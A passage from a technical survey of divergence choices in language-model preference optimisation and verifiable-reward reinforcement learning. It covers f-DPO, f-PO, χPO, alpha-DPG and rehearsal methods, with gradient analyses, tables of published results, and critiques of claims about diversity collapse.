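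Chi-squared fails the condition because f′(u) = 2(u − 1) equals −2 at u = 0. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the chi-squared target at β = 0.05 has ratios u of 2, 1 and 0. The formula β f′(u) then puts the second and third answers 0.1 apart, although their rewards differ by 0.9. Even a perfectly trained model would imply that people prefer the second answer to the third 52% of the time, while the rewards imply 71%. Total variation also fails, because its f′ takes only two values and has no inverse.

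### How much each answer moves

Since q₀ is fixed, the gradient of f′(u) is u f″(u) ∇ln q. Writing m for the margin inside σ, gradient descent moves the parameters along

β σ(−m) · [ w(u_w) ∇ln q(y_w) − w(u_l) ∇ln q(y_l) ], with w(u) = u f″(u)

The logistic factor σ(−m) is the same for both answers, but the weight w depends on how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference. The table uses the Jensen-Shannon generator of Wang and colleagues, which is twice the one used earlier.

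| Penalty | Weight w(u) | u = 0.1 | u = 1 | u = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Alpha family, α = ½ | u^(−½) | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Forward KL | 1/u | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1/(1 + u) | 0.91 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Training starts at u = 1, where every penalty weights the two answers equally, so the first step differs between penalties only in size. Later, the preferred answer might become ten times as likely as under the reference model, and the rejected one a tenth as likely. DPO would still weight them equally, but forward KL would weight the rejected answer 100 times as heavily as the preferred one, and Jensen-Shannon 10 times as heavily.

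The logistic factor limits this imbalance. At β = 0.1, with the preferred answer at u = 1, the weight on the rejected answer times the logistic factor is 0.5 under forward KL when u_l is 1. This product rises to 2.9 when u_l is 0.1, then falls to 0.005 when u_l is 0.01. Under DPO, it is 0.50, 0.44 and 0.39 at the same three values of u_l. Forward KL therefore lowers the probability of a rejected answer quickly and then almost stops, while DPO keeps lowering it for much longer.

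The next table shows how much one answer's probability would have to change to produce a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.1 if the other answer's probability stayed fixed.

| Penalty | Preferred answer rises to | Or rejected answer falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | 22,000 times its reference probability | 1/22,000 |
| Alpha family, α = ½ | impossible | 1/36 |
| Forward KL | impossible | 1/11 |
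| Jensen-Shannon | impossible | 1/44,000 |

Three of the entries are impossible because f′ has an upper limit under those penalties. Under forward KL, for example, f′(u) = −1/u never exceeds zero, so making the preferred answer more likely adds at most 0.1 to the margin.

The ratio u is computed over a whole answer, so it can become extreme. If a 200-token answer loses 0.05 nats of log-probability per token, u falls to about 1/22,000. This is harmless for a rejected answer, because the logistic factor is then practically zero. But if the preferred answer loses that much while the rejected one stays at u = 1, the logistic factor is close to 1 and the preferred answer gets a weight of about 22,000 under forward KL, so a few such pairs can dominate a batch.

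### Accuracy, diversity and calibration

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They measured accuracy, presumably the share of test pairs in which the model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer. To measure diversity, they sampled 25 answers per prompt and calculated their entropy and the share of distinct two-word sequences.

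| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct pairs of words, temperature 1 | Distinct pairs of words, temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 | 0.657 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 | 0.644 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 | 0.695 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 | 0.669 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 | 0.666 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 | 0.708 |

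Reverse KL had the highest accuracy and the lowest entropy, while forward KL had the lowest accuracy and the highest entropy. If accuracy means what it seems to, forward KL was only slightly better than chance, possibly because of its extreme weights. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.4 increased the share of distinct word pairs far more than any change of penalty did. The table has only one result per penalty, and another β might have moved reverse KL along the same trade-off between accuracy and entropy.

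The ranking changed when GPT-4 judged answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench. Jensen-Shannon beat reverse KL and the alpha-divergence, which did slightly better than forward KL. Accuracy on recorded pairs therefore does not reliably predict the quality of a model's answers.

Wang and colleagues compared f-DPO with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on film reviews, with GPT-2-large as the model and a sentiment classifier as the true reward. f-DPO earned more reward for a given divergence from the reference model, even though PPO trained on the true reward. PPO was unstable when they subtracted a forward-KL or Jensen-Shannon penalty from the reward, which they attribute to the wide range of these penalties. But PPO treats the reward as fixed, and freezing either penalty (β t ln t for forward KL, with t = q₀/q) gives the wrong gradient. PPO did better when they added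 these penalties to the loss as a separate term.

They also found that calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose during training under every penalty, and that a larger β (they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9) limited the rise. They prove that fine-tuning can increase the error by at most the average of 2√(2·KL) over prompts, where KL compares the models before and after. The bound is a reason to stay close to a well-calibrated model, but it is loose, since it already equals 1, the largest possible error, at a KL of 0.125 nats.

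### f-PO: a divergence between preference probabilities

In f-DPO, the divergence measures distance from the reference model, and a logistic loss always measures the fit to the human choices. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the loss used for that fit. The model's implied probability that people prefer y_w is s = σ(m), where m = β ln u_w − β ln u_l is DPO's margin. The target probability is 1 − ε for the recorded choice and ε for the opposite one. The loss is an f-divergence between the target distribution (1 − ε, ε) and the model's distribution (s, 1 − s).

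With forward KL from label to model, this is cross-entropy, which becomes the DPO loss as ε goes to zero. With reverse KL it is EXO, which Ji, Lu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Han and colleagues call DPO the reverse-KL case because they write the model first in the divergence. In the terms used here, DPO combines a reverse-KL penalty with a forward-KL fit to the labels. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) also describes DPO as minimising a forward KL, and proposes reverse KL instead for image generators.

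The pushes on the margin are those of a two-token vocabulary:

- forward KL: (1 − ε) − s
- reverse KL: s(1 − s) · [ ln((1 − ε)/ε) − m ]

At ε = 0.01, when the model gives even odds to the two responses in a pair (m = 0), the gradient has magnitude 0.49 under forward KL and 1.15 under reverse KL. When the model confidently ranks the pair opposite to the label, with m = −5, the magnitudes are 0.98 and 0.06. Reverse KL therefore gives very little gradient on the pairs where the model's ranking most strongly contradicts the label, which limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes the model slow to correct confident mistakes.

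Han and colleagues tested the losses on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's helpfulness data, again with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won, with GPT-4 as the judge, against either the model before preference training or the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, against starting model | Summaries, against preferred answers | Dialogue, against starting model | Dialogue, against preferred answers |
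|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| f-PO | 84.0 | 61.5 | 80.5 | 56.0 |

The f-PO rows use an alpha-divergence. On the dialogue data, α = 0.1, which is close to reverse KL, worked best. The DPO and EXO figures come from the EXO paper, not from new runs.

The gains from the divergence were much smaller on newer models. With Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, Han and colleagues replaced DPO's log-ratios with the score from SimPO, so the fair comparison is with SimPO rather than DPO. SimPO is another preference method, which averages log-probabilities over the answer's length and needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, f-PO's length-adjusted win rate exceeded SimPO's by 0.6 to 2.2 points in four settings. With the instruction-tuned Llama model, DPO scored 40.3%, SimPO 44.7% and f-PO 45.3%. Han and colleagues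 report the best result over a range of α, which favours f-PO in such close comparisons.

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) argues that the pairwise f-PO loss does not in general keep the original optimum. The reason, as in supervised training on single tokens, is that only forward KL gives the right average when a recorded choice stands in for the true probability. If 70% of people prefer A to B, DPO settles at s = 0.70. Averaging the reverse-KL push over the two possible labels instead gives an optimum of m = 0.4 · ln((1 − ε)/ε), so s depends on ε, a smoothing constant that the developer chooses. It is 0.86 at ε = 0.01 and 0.94 at ε = 0.001.

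### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Like a policy that exploits a reward model, DPO can over-optimise: its loss keeps improving while the answers get worse. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, attribute this partly to the weakness of the KL penalty and propose chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO). To get round the problem at zero, they add the two penalties together:

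f(u) = ½(u − 1)² + u ln u, so f′(u) = u + ln u

The logarithm keeps every target probability positive, and the term u penalises large increases. The main code change is to replace ln u with u + ln u in the DPO loss. χPO also clips the margin to a fixed range. The guarantee is unchanged for any positive KL weight up to the chi-squared weight.

The gradient weight is now 1 + u, so an answer that has become more likely gets more weight. The margin also grows much faster than in DPO, so the logistic factor shuts off the update much sooner, which limits departures from the reference model despite the larger weight. At β = 0.1, χPO reaches a reward difference of 1 when the preferred answer becomes 8.8 times as likely as under the reference model, while DPO needs a factor of 22,000.

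The guarantee compares the trained model with any other model q* that one might have wanted. It uses the coverage coefficient

C = Σ q*(y)²/q₀(y) = 1 + χ²(q*, q₀)

averaged over prompts. If q* always gives an answer that the reference model writes half the time, C is 2; if the reference model writes it once in a thousand times, C is 1,000. With n training pairs and a suitable β, the true reward of χPO's model falls short of that of q* by at most a constant times √(C/n). For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the largest C of any model that training could have produced, which may be enormous.

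The proof uses two facts. First, a reward learned from the reference model's answers is accurate on average on those answers, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average error under another model is larger by at most a factor of about √C. Second, χPO's model maximises its own implied reward minus the mixed penalty, so favouring answers that the data hardly cover does little to increase this objective.

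The data need to cover only q*, not every possible answer, but the other assumptions are demanding. The answers in the pairs must come from the reference model, and human choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model. The network must be able to represent the optimal model, and its implied rewards must be bounded. The best β depends on C, which developers do not know; without that knowledge, the bound grows with C instead of √C. The constant also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

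Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible answers. With 100 training pairs, there is a 13% chance that none contains the rare answers B or C. Two reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one. The table shows the resulting models at β = 0.1.

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
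|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

DPO's average true reward is 0.20, below the reference model's 0.26, while χPO's is 0.47. A larger β raises DPO's reward to at most about 0.42, at β = 0.22. The example also shows a known side effect of DPO, in which both answers in the data, A and D, become less likely and their probability moves to an answer that appears in no pair.

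### Tests and extensions from 2026

No one appears to have independently repeated the comparison by Wang and colleagues with β tuned for each penalty, so their ranking remains unconfirmed. χPO has been tested outside the conditions of its guarantee, which requires the answers to come from the reference model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, tested it by training models on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose answers come from many language models, including GPT-4.

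When used to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, χPO at its best epoch beat the starting model in 70.7% of comparisons. With Mistral-7B, it won 82.8%. DPO with an added supervised loss, another remedy for over-optimisation, won 69.7% and 72.4% respectively. Huang and colleagues prove that this remedy can fail where χPO succeeds, and the Mistral result is consistent with χPO being better. The 1-point difference on Llama is smaller than the standard errors of about 1.6 points. The comparison did not include plain DPO, so it does not measure how much the chi-squared term adds.

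PEPO, the method Barla and colleagues propose, had win rates of 76.1% and 87.2%. It keeps DPO's KL-based margin but trains several models on separate parts of the data and favours answers to which they all assign high probability. In separate runs, plain DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, and stopping at the lowest validation loss did not select the best version. PEPO's lead suggests that using disagreement between models can also guard against over-optimisation, without a stronger divergence. In a small synthetic problem where the answers did come from the reference model, χPO came closer to PEPO.

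*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) applies the same combination of chi-squared and KL penalties to data that include ratings, and proves a guarantee that again depends only on how well the data cover the comparison model. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) addresses the loss of probability on preferred answers. Its SquaredPO loss instead uses the generator ½(ln u)², which is convex only for u below e (about 2.7). The gradient weight is (1 − ln u)/u, which is 33 at u = 0.1 and zero at u = e. The gradient therefore strongly raises the probability of a preferred answer that has become less likely, and stops raising it once the answer is e times as likely as under the reference model.

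## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: keeping more than one solution

Some answers need no reward model because a program can check them. For example, a proof assistant can check a proof, and a database query can be run to see whether it returns the right rows. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives accepted answers a reward of 1 and all others 0. This training usually makes a single attempt more likely to be correct, but repeated attempts often become so similar that they add little.

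Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for the proof assistant Lean. GRPO without a penalty raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 55.3% to 70.0%. But the share of theorems it proved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 86.5% to 81.0%. On one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof all 16 times.

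### How a reward for correctness narrows a model

Suppose that the base model writes a correct solution A 9% of the time, a different correct solution B 1% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 90%. The gradient of expected reward with respect to an answer's logit is q(R − c), where q is the answer's probability, R is its reward (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), and c is the model's current accuracy. With a step size of 1, the first step therefore raises A's logit by 0.081 and B's by 0.009. The two solutions earn the same reward, but A's logit rises nine times as much because the model already writes A nine times as often.

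If training continues with small, exact steps on free logits, then by the time accuracy reaches 99%, A has a probability of 98.6% and B 0.4%. B is rarer than before training, although it was always correct. This happens without sampling noise or any limit on the model's capacity. With real samples, B can become even rarer, because a solution that no longer appears in any batch earns no reward.

### f-DPG: writing the target down

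One remedy is to specify the distribution that training should reach. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) separates the choice of this target from the choice of divergence. Its method, f-DPG, extends the earlier distributional policy gradients algorithm. It requires only that the target p(y) = P(y)/Z be computable up to the constant Z. P can be the base model's probability multiplied by 1 for acceptable outputs and 0 for others, or the reward-tilted reference model of RLHF. The target can also express a property of the whole distribution, such as an equal number of men and women among the people mentioned.

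Training then follows the general f-divergence gradient on the model's own samples. With a generator g in the inverted convention, it is

∇D = E_{y∼q} [ g′(q(y)/p(y)) ∇ ln q(y) ]

The reward −g′(q/p) is the function a(r). The table shows its values for the example after the collapse, when the model's probabilities are 0.986 for A, 0.004 for B and 0.010 for wrong answers. The target keeps the base model's proportions among correct answers, so its probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

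| Divergence | Reward | Wrong answer, r = 0 | A, r = 0.91 | B, r = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | r | 0 | 0.91 | 25 |
| Alpha family, α = ½ | 2(√r − 1) | −2 | −0.09 | 8 |
| Jensen-Shannon (doubled) | ln(1 + r) − ln 2 | −0.69 | −0.04 | 2.56 |
| Total variation | ½ if r > 1, −½ if r < 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverse KL | ln r − 1 | −∞ | −1.09 | 2.22 |
| None (correctness only) | 1 or 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

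Every divergence now rewards B more than A, which a reward based on correctness alone cannot do because both are correct. Total variation even treats A like a wrong answer, because the model writes A too often.

The rewards depend on Z, which is not known in advance. Importance sampling estimates it from the model's own outputs, since Z is the average of P(y)/q(y) under q. Under reverse KL, an error in this estimate adds the same constant to every reward for a prompt, so subtracting the average reward removes it. Under forward KL, the error multiplies all the rewards for that prompt by the same factor. Under Jensen-Shannon and total variation, the error can change which outputs count as too likely.

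Go and colleagues compared four divergences on thirteen tasks, including reducing gender bias, summarising without factual errors and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task. Jensen-Shannon often beat forward KL, even when results were measured by forward KL to the target. A plausible reason is that the forward-KL reward is noisier, since it grows in proportion to r while the Jensen-Shannon reward grows only logarithmically. The differences persisted as the models grew from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

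### Alpha-DPG: the base model without its wrong answers

Kruszewski and colleagues apply f-DPG to checkable answers. Their target is the base model q₀ with its wrong answers removed:

p(y) = q₀(y) v(y) / Z

Here v(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Z is the base model's accuracy on the problem. This distribution has the smallest KL(p‖q₀) of all distributions that produce only correct answers. It is also the limit of the ordinary RLHF target as the penalty weight β goes to zero.

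Reverse KL to this target is infinite, because a softmax model gives every wrong answer some probability. The method, alpha-DPG, uses alpha-divergences instead, with the reward

min( r^α − 1, 10 )

The α in the paper is 1 minus the α used here. At α = 1 this is forward KL. When α is near 0, r^α is about 1 for any correct answer and 0 for any wrong one, so the method becomes ordinary training on correctness. The factor 1/α is left out because it only changes the scale.

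The cap of 10 limits the noise from correct answers that the current model rarely writes, whose ratios can be very large. Kruszewski and colleagues report that training without the cap is unstable at α of ½ and above. However, they normally estimate Z from the same four answers that they train on. The estimated ratio is then an answer's value of q₀v/q divided by the average over the four, so it cannot exceed 4. If the code does exactly this, the cap never takes effect. The cap would matter with a separate estimate of Z. They tried one computed from 128 base-model answers, and it gave no clear advantage.

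An identity from the paper explains what α controls. Let c be the model's accuracy and q_c its distribution over correct answers, rescaled to sum to 1. Then

D_α(p‖q) = (1 − c^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)) + c^(1−α) · D_α(p‖q_c)

The first term penalizes wrong answers, and the second penalizes distorting the mix of correct ones. At α = 0.001, reducing errors from 1% to 0.1% lowers the first term by 9, while keeping only one of ten equally likely solutions raises the second by about 2.3. If a model can reduce its errors this much only by collapsing to one solution, collapsing therefore lowers the total. At α = 1, the same reduction in errors lowers the first term by only 0.009, and dropping a solution entirely incurs an infinite penalty. A small α therefore has much the same effect as a small β in RLHF.

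The value of α also changes how much each problem counts. At the start of training, q equals q₀ and every correct answer has the ratio 1/Z, so within a problem all f-divergences give a gradient in the same direction as the plain correctness reward. If the model solves one problem 1% of the time and another half the time, then with exact values of Z a correct answer to the harder problem gets 50 times the weight of a correct answer to the easier one at α = 1, 7 times at α = ½ and about the same weight near α = 0. The four-answer estimate allows a much smaller range of weights, but it still gives hard problems more weight. Some of the gain in coverage may come from this weighting rather than from greater variety within each problem.

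Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also minimizes forward KL to the same target. It samples answers from the base model, discards the wrong ones and trains on the rest with cross-entropy. If it keeps all the correct answers, it omits the factor 1/Z and gives easy problems more weight.

### Results on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 solvable problems for 200 steps and held out 200 problems for testing. The last column gives the entropy of the model's choice of lemmas, which measures how varied that choice is.

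| Training | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved in 256 attempts (%) | Entropy of lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 86.5 | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.0 | 81.0 | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 60.7 | 87.0 | 3.94 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7 | 86.0 | 3.23 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 1 | 61.8 | 88.0 | 3.90 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.75 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 3.87 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.1 | 67.0 | 86.0 | 3.47 |
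| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.04 | 69.6 | 86.0 | 3.16 |
| Alpha-DPG, α = 0.001 | 71.7 | 81.5 | 2.54 |

Lowering α raises precision and reduces coverage fairly smoothly, and at α = 0.001 the method behaves like GRPO, as expected from the formula. At α = 0.75, only three problems that the base model could solve became unsolvable. Training with GRPO or α = 0.001 made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but more of the hard ones became unsolvable than at α = 0.75.

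Each problem counts for half a percentage point in the third column, so the highest coverage, at α = 0.75, amounts to four more problems than the base model solved. Coverage also varies between neighbouring settings, from 81.5% at α = 0.03 to 86.0% at α = 0.04. The difference between the two ends of the α range is therefore more convincing than the lead of any single setting. The bonus for unlikely proofs, which needs no explicit target, matches α = 0.1.

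None of the methods seems to have produced new kinds of proof. Kruszewski and colleagues checked this for only one theorem, and the trained models' proofs of it were already highly probable under the base model.

### Rehearsing the base model's answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, keep the correctness reward but change the penalty. They first sample eight answers to each training problem from the base model. Problems it solves at least six times (seven for a stronger model) go into a rehearsal set, each with one correct answer. The remaining problems get ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty. On the rehearsal set, the only loss is a divergence from the base model, computed on the stored answers, so training needs no reference model in memory.

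With forward KL, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the base model's own correct answers. With Jensen-Shannon, the loss gradient instead weights ∇ln q for a stored answer by ½u·ln((1 + u)/(2u)), where u = q/q₀. For the alpha-divergences that Li and colleagues tested, the weight is (u^(1−α) − u)/α.

| Loss on a stored answer | u = 0.01 | u = 0.1 | u = 0.5 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
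| Forward KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| α = 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0 | −1.06 |
| α = 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0 | −1.29 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.29 |

Forward KL keeps raising the probability of a stored answer, however likely that answer already is. With many samples from the base model, these increases would balance one another, but with only one answer per problem, the model can memorise that answer. The other losses keep the answer at its original probability, though Jensen-Shannon does little to restore an answer whose probability has fallen close to zero.

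The paper's most direct test of variety starts from a model that writes database queries in five styles, recognisable from their opening words. After reinforcement learning, Li and colleagues sampled 32 answers per question and counted the styles. With a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in the same style, while forward KL preserved much more variety.

The reverse-KL target does not require this outcome. Suppose two equally common styles succeed 60% and 55% of the time. If training removes only the wrong answers, the styles end up in the ratio 60 to 55. But if the model cannot learn which answers within a style are wrong, it can raise its reward only by shifting probability to the more reliable style. At β = 0.01, the KL weight in the paper's main reverse-KL runs, the best mixture then favors that style by e⁵ to 1, or about 150 to 1, which nearly removes the other style.

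The main experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Bird, a set of database questions. The table also shows results on Spider, another such set, and on six mathematics tests the model did not train for. One attempt means the model's most likely answer. The mathematics column averages the share of problems solved within 8 to 64 attempts, depending on the test.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, one attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, many attempts |
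|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| No penalty (DAPO) | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.63 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Rehearsal, α = 0.2 | 60.1 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.90 |
| Rehearsal, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| Rehearsal, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

DAPO is a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty. Adding a reverse-KL penalty to it improved results with 16 attempts on both database tests but worsened them in mathematics. On Bird, forward and reverse KL performed almost equally. Forward KL's advantage is in skills outside the training data, which suggests that it mainly prevents forgetting.

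Li and colleagues attribute the differences to the divergence, but the reverse-KL run also lacked stored answers and separate treatment of easy problems. The run with α = 0.2 had both, and its divergence is close to reverse KL. In mathematics it scored 9.5 points more than the reverse-KL penalty and only 3.1 less than rehearsal with forward KL, so most of the improvement seems to come from rehearsal itself. The remaining 3.1 points may partly reflect the strength of the penalty. Both runs multiplied the loss by 0.01, but the forward-KL gradient has full weight from the start of training, when the α = 0.2 loss has no gradient. Strength clearly matters for Jensen-Shannon, whose score on Spider with 16 attempts rose from 80.8 to 84.1 when the multiplier went from 0.01 to 0.2.

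With these settings, no method reached the base model's 16-attempt score on either database test. Applying both losses to all the training problems did reach it on Bird, at 76.6, but the one-attempt score fell to 57.4. With a 32-billion-parameter model, Jensen-Shannon rehearsal raised the Bird score from 65.0 to 70.5 with one attempt and from 79.8 to 81.9 with 16. GRPO raised the one-attempt score to 69.4 but lowered the 16-attempt score to 78.8.

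Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics and measured its average score with many attempts per problem. It scored 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with the reverse-KL penalty, 70.4 with forward-KL rehearsal and 70.7 with Jensen-Shannon. The base model scored 65.4, so even GRPO widened the range of problems that the model could solve here. The averages for a single attempt ranged from 40.6 to 42.3.

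### Targets over a group of sampled answers

A less compute-intensive approach compares distributions over only the few answers sampled for each prompt. *APO* (Wang, 2025) samples eight answers and standardises their rewards, as GRPO does. The target distribution is a softmax of these standardised rewards. The model's distribution over the group is a softmax of ln q − ln q_old, scaled by a temperature, where q_old is the model that generated the answers. APO minimises an alpha-divergence between the two distributions, which weights each answer's gradient by r^α.

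APO also changes α during training, starting at 0.9, near forward KL, and moving towards 0.35 only when the model is both confident and improving. If the model is confident but its reward has stalled, α goes back up. Wang reports that α values below about 0.3 caused entropy to collapse without a clear gain in reward.

Five training runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics all ended with a reward of about 0.6 to 0.7, whether α was fixed, scheduled or replaced by another method. Wang concludes that the divergence had little effect on this task. The form of the gradient makes a larger effect unlikely. As written, the algorithm makes one update per batch, when q still equals q_old and the model's distribution over the group is uniform. With rewards of 0 and 1, r then takes only two values in each group, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, so every α gives the same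 gradient direction within a group as GRPO does. α changes how much weight hard problems get. At α = 0.9, the only correct answer in a group of eight counts 3.4 times as much as one of four correct answers. The ratio is 2.0 at α = 0.35 and 1.5 under GRPO.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* uses a similar group target in a method called DMPO, which adds a second loss to GRPO. The target is a softmax of the rewards, without any reference to the base model, so equally good answers should become equally likely. The model's group distribution q is a softmax of each answer's average log-probability per token. DMPO minimises the squared difference between target and model as a stable substitute for forward KL. Where forward KL pushes answer i by p_i − q_i, the squared error gives

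(2/G) · q_i · [ (p_i − q_i) − Σ_j q_j (p_j − q_j) ]

for a group of G answers. The factor q_i, which forward KL avoids, is back. It does less harm here than usual because averaging over tokens keeps the group probabilities close together.

Averaging also makes the target hard to reach. If the answers in a group have an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, an answer that becomes certain can get at most e^0.3, or 1.35, times the share of one that stays the same. Even if the two distributions matched, the average log-probabilities, not the probabilities of whole answers, would follow the rewards. This does not support the paper's claim that the model would then sample answers in proportion to their exponentiated rewards.

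The tests used optimisation puzzles such as route planning, which have many valid solutions of differing quality. DMPO scored 43.9% for quality on the text puzzles and 43.1% on the visual ones, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. It also gained 2.0% in mathematical reasoning. These scores measure solution quality, so they support the claim about variety only indirectly. When rewards are graded, a GRPO target without an entropy term puts all probability on the best answer, and training with forward KL to that target would also collapse to that answer. DMPO's softmax target may therefore matter more than the direction of its KL.

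The source of the samples can matter as much as the formula for the loss. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) uses a squared log-ratio, ½(ln q − ln p)². On the model's own samples this is the k2 estimate, whose average gradient is that of reverse KL. The same loss has a different average gradient when the samples come from another source. If they come from the target, training minimises ½E_p[(ln r)²], which is equivalent to giving the model's own samples a reward of r ln r. For solution B in the collapsed example, this reward is 80, compared with 25 under forward KL and 3.2 for the log-ratio of reverse KL. Adding stored correct answers to a batch can therefore restore forgotten solutions without changing the loss code.

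### Does reverse KL cause the collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues stress that the optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty keeps equally rewarded answers in the same relative proportions as the reference model. This counts against the explanation in Kruszewski and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which all blame the narrowing of answers on reverse KL's mode-seeking character. The opening example narrowed without a KL penalty, as did the GRPO run on Lean that lost the most coverage.

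Reverse KL does not quickly reverse the narrowing. With A at 98.6% and B at 0.4%, the correctness reward with a reverse-KL penalty of β = 0.1 raises A's logit by 0.0018 and B's by 0.0013, so the gap between them still widens slightly. Forward KL to the filtered target lowers A's logit by 0.086 and raises B's by 0.096. The difference again comes from the factor q in the gradient of the reverse-KL objective.

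A stronger penalty from the start can prevent much of the loss. On Lean, GRPO with β = 0.1 solved 174 of the 200 problems within 256 attempts, and alpha-DPG with forward KL solved 176. Their single-attempt accuracy and variety of lemmas were also nearly the same. It is uncertain whether this shows that reverse KL preserves variety about as well as forward KL, because GRPO's usual penalty, the k3 estimate, may have supplied a forward-KL gradient. The same doubt applies to the reverse-KL runs of Li and colleagues, who followed the standard GRPO implementation.

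Supervised fine-tuning may also remove some variety before reinforcement learning begins. Zucchet and Linderman measured a drop in entropy from fine-tuning. A comparison that starts from a fine-tuned model cannot show that loss.

Kruszewski and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether a model loses variety because of the path of training or its end point. Training would start near forward KL and move gradually towards reverse KL. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL throughout, the path would matter. Otherwise, the lower variety would be due to the optimum that a limited model can reach. APO's schedule moves in this order, but Wang measured only rewards, not variety.
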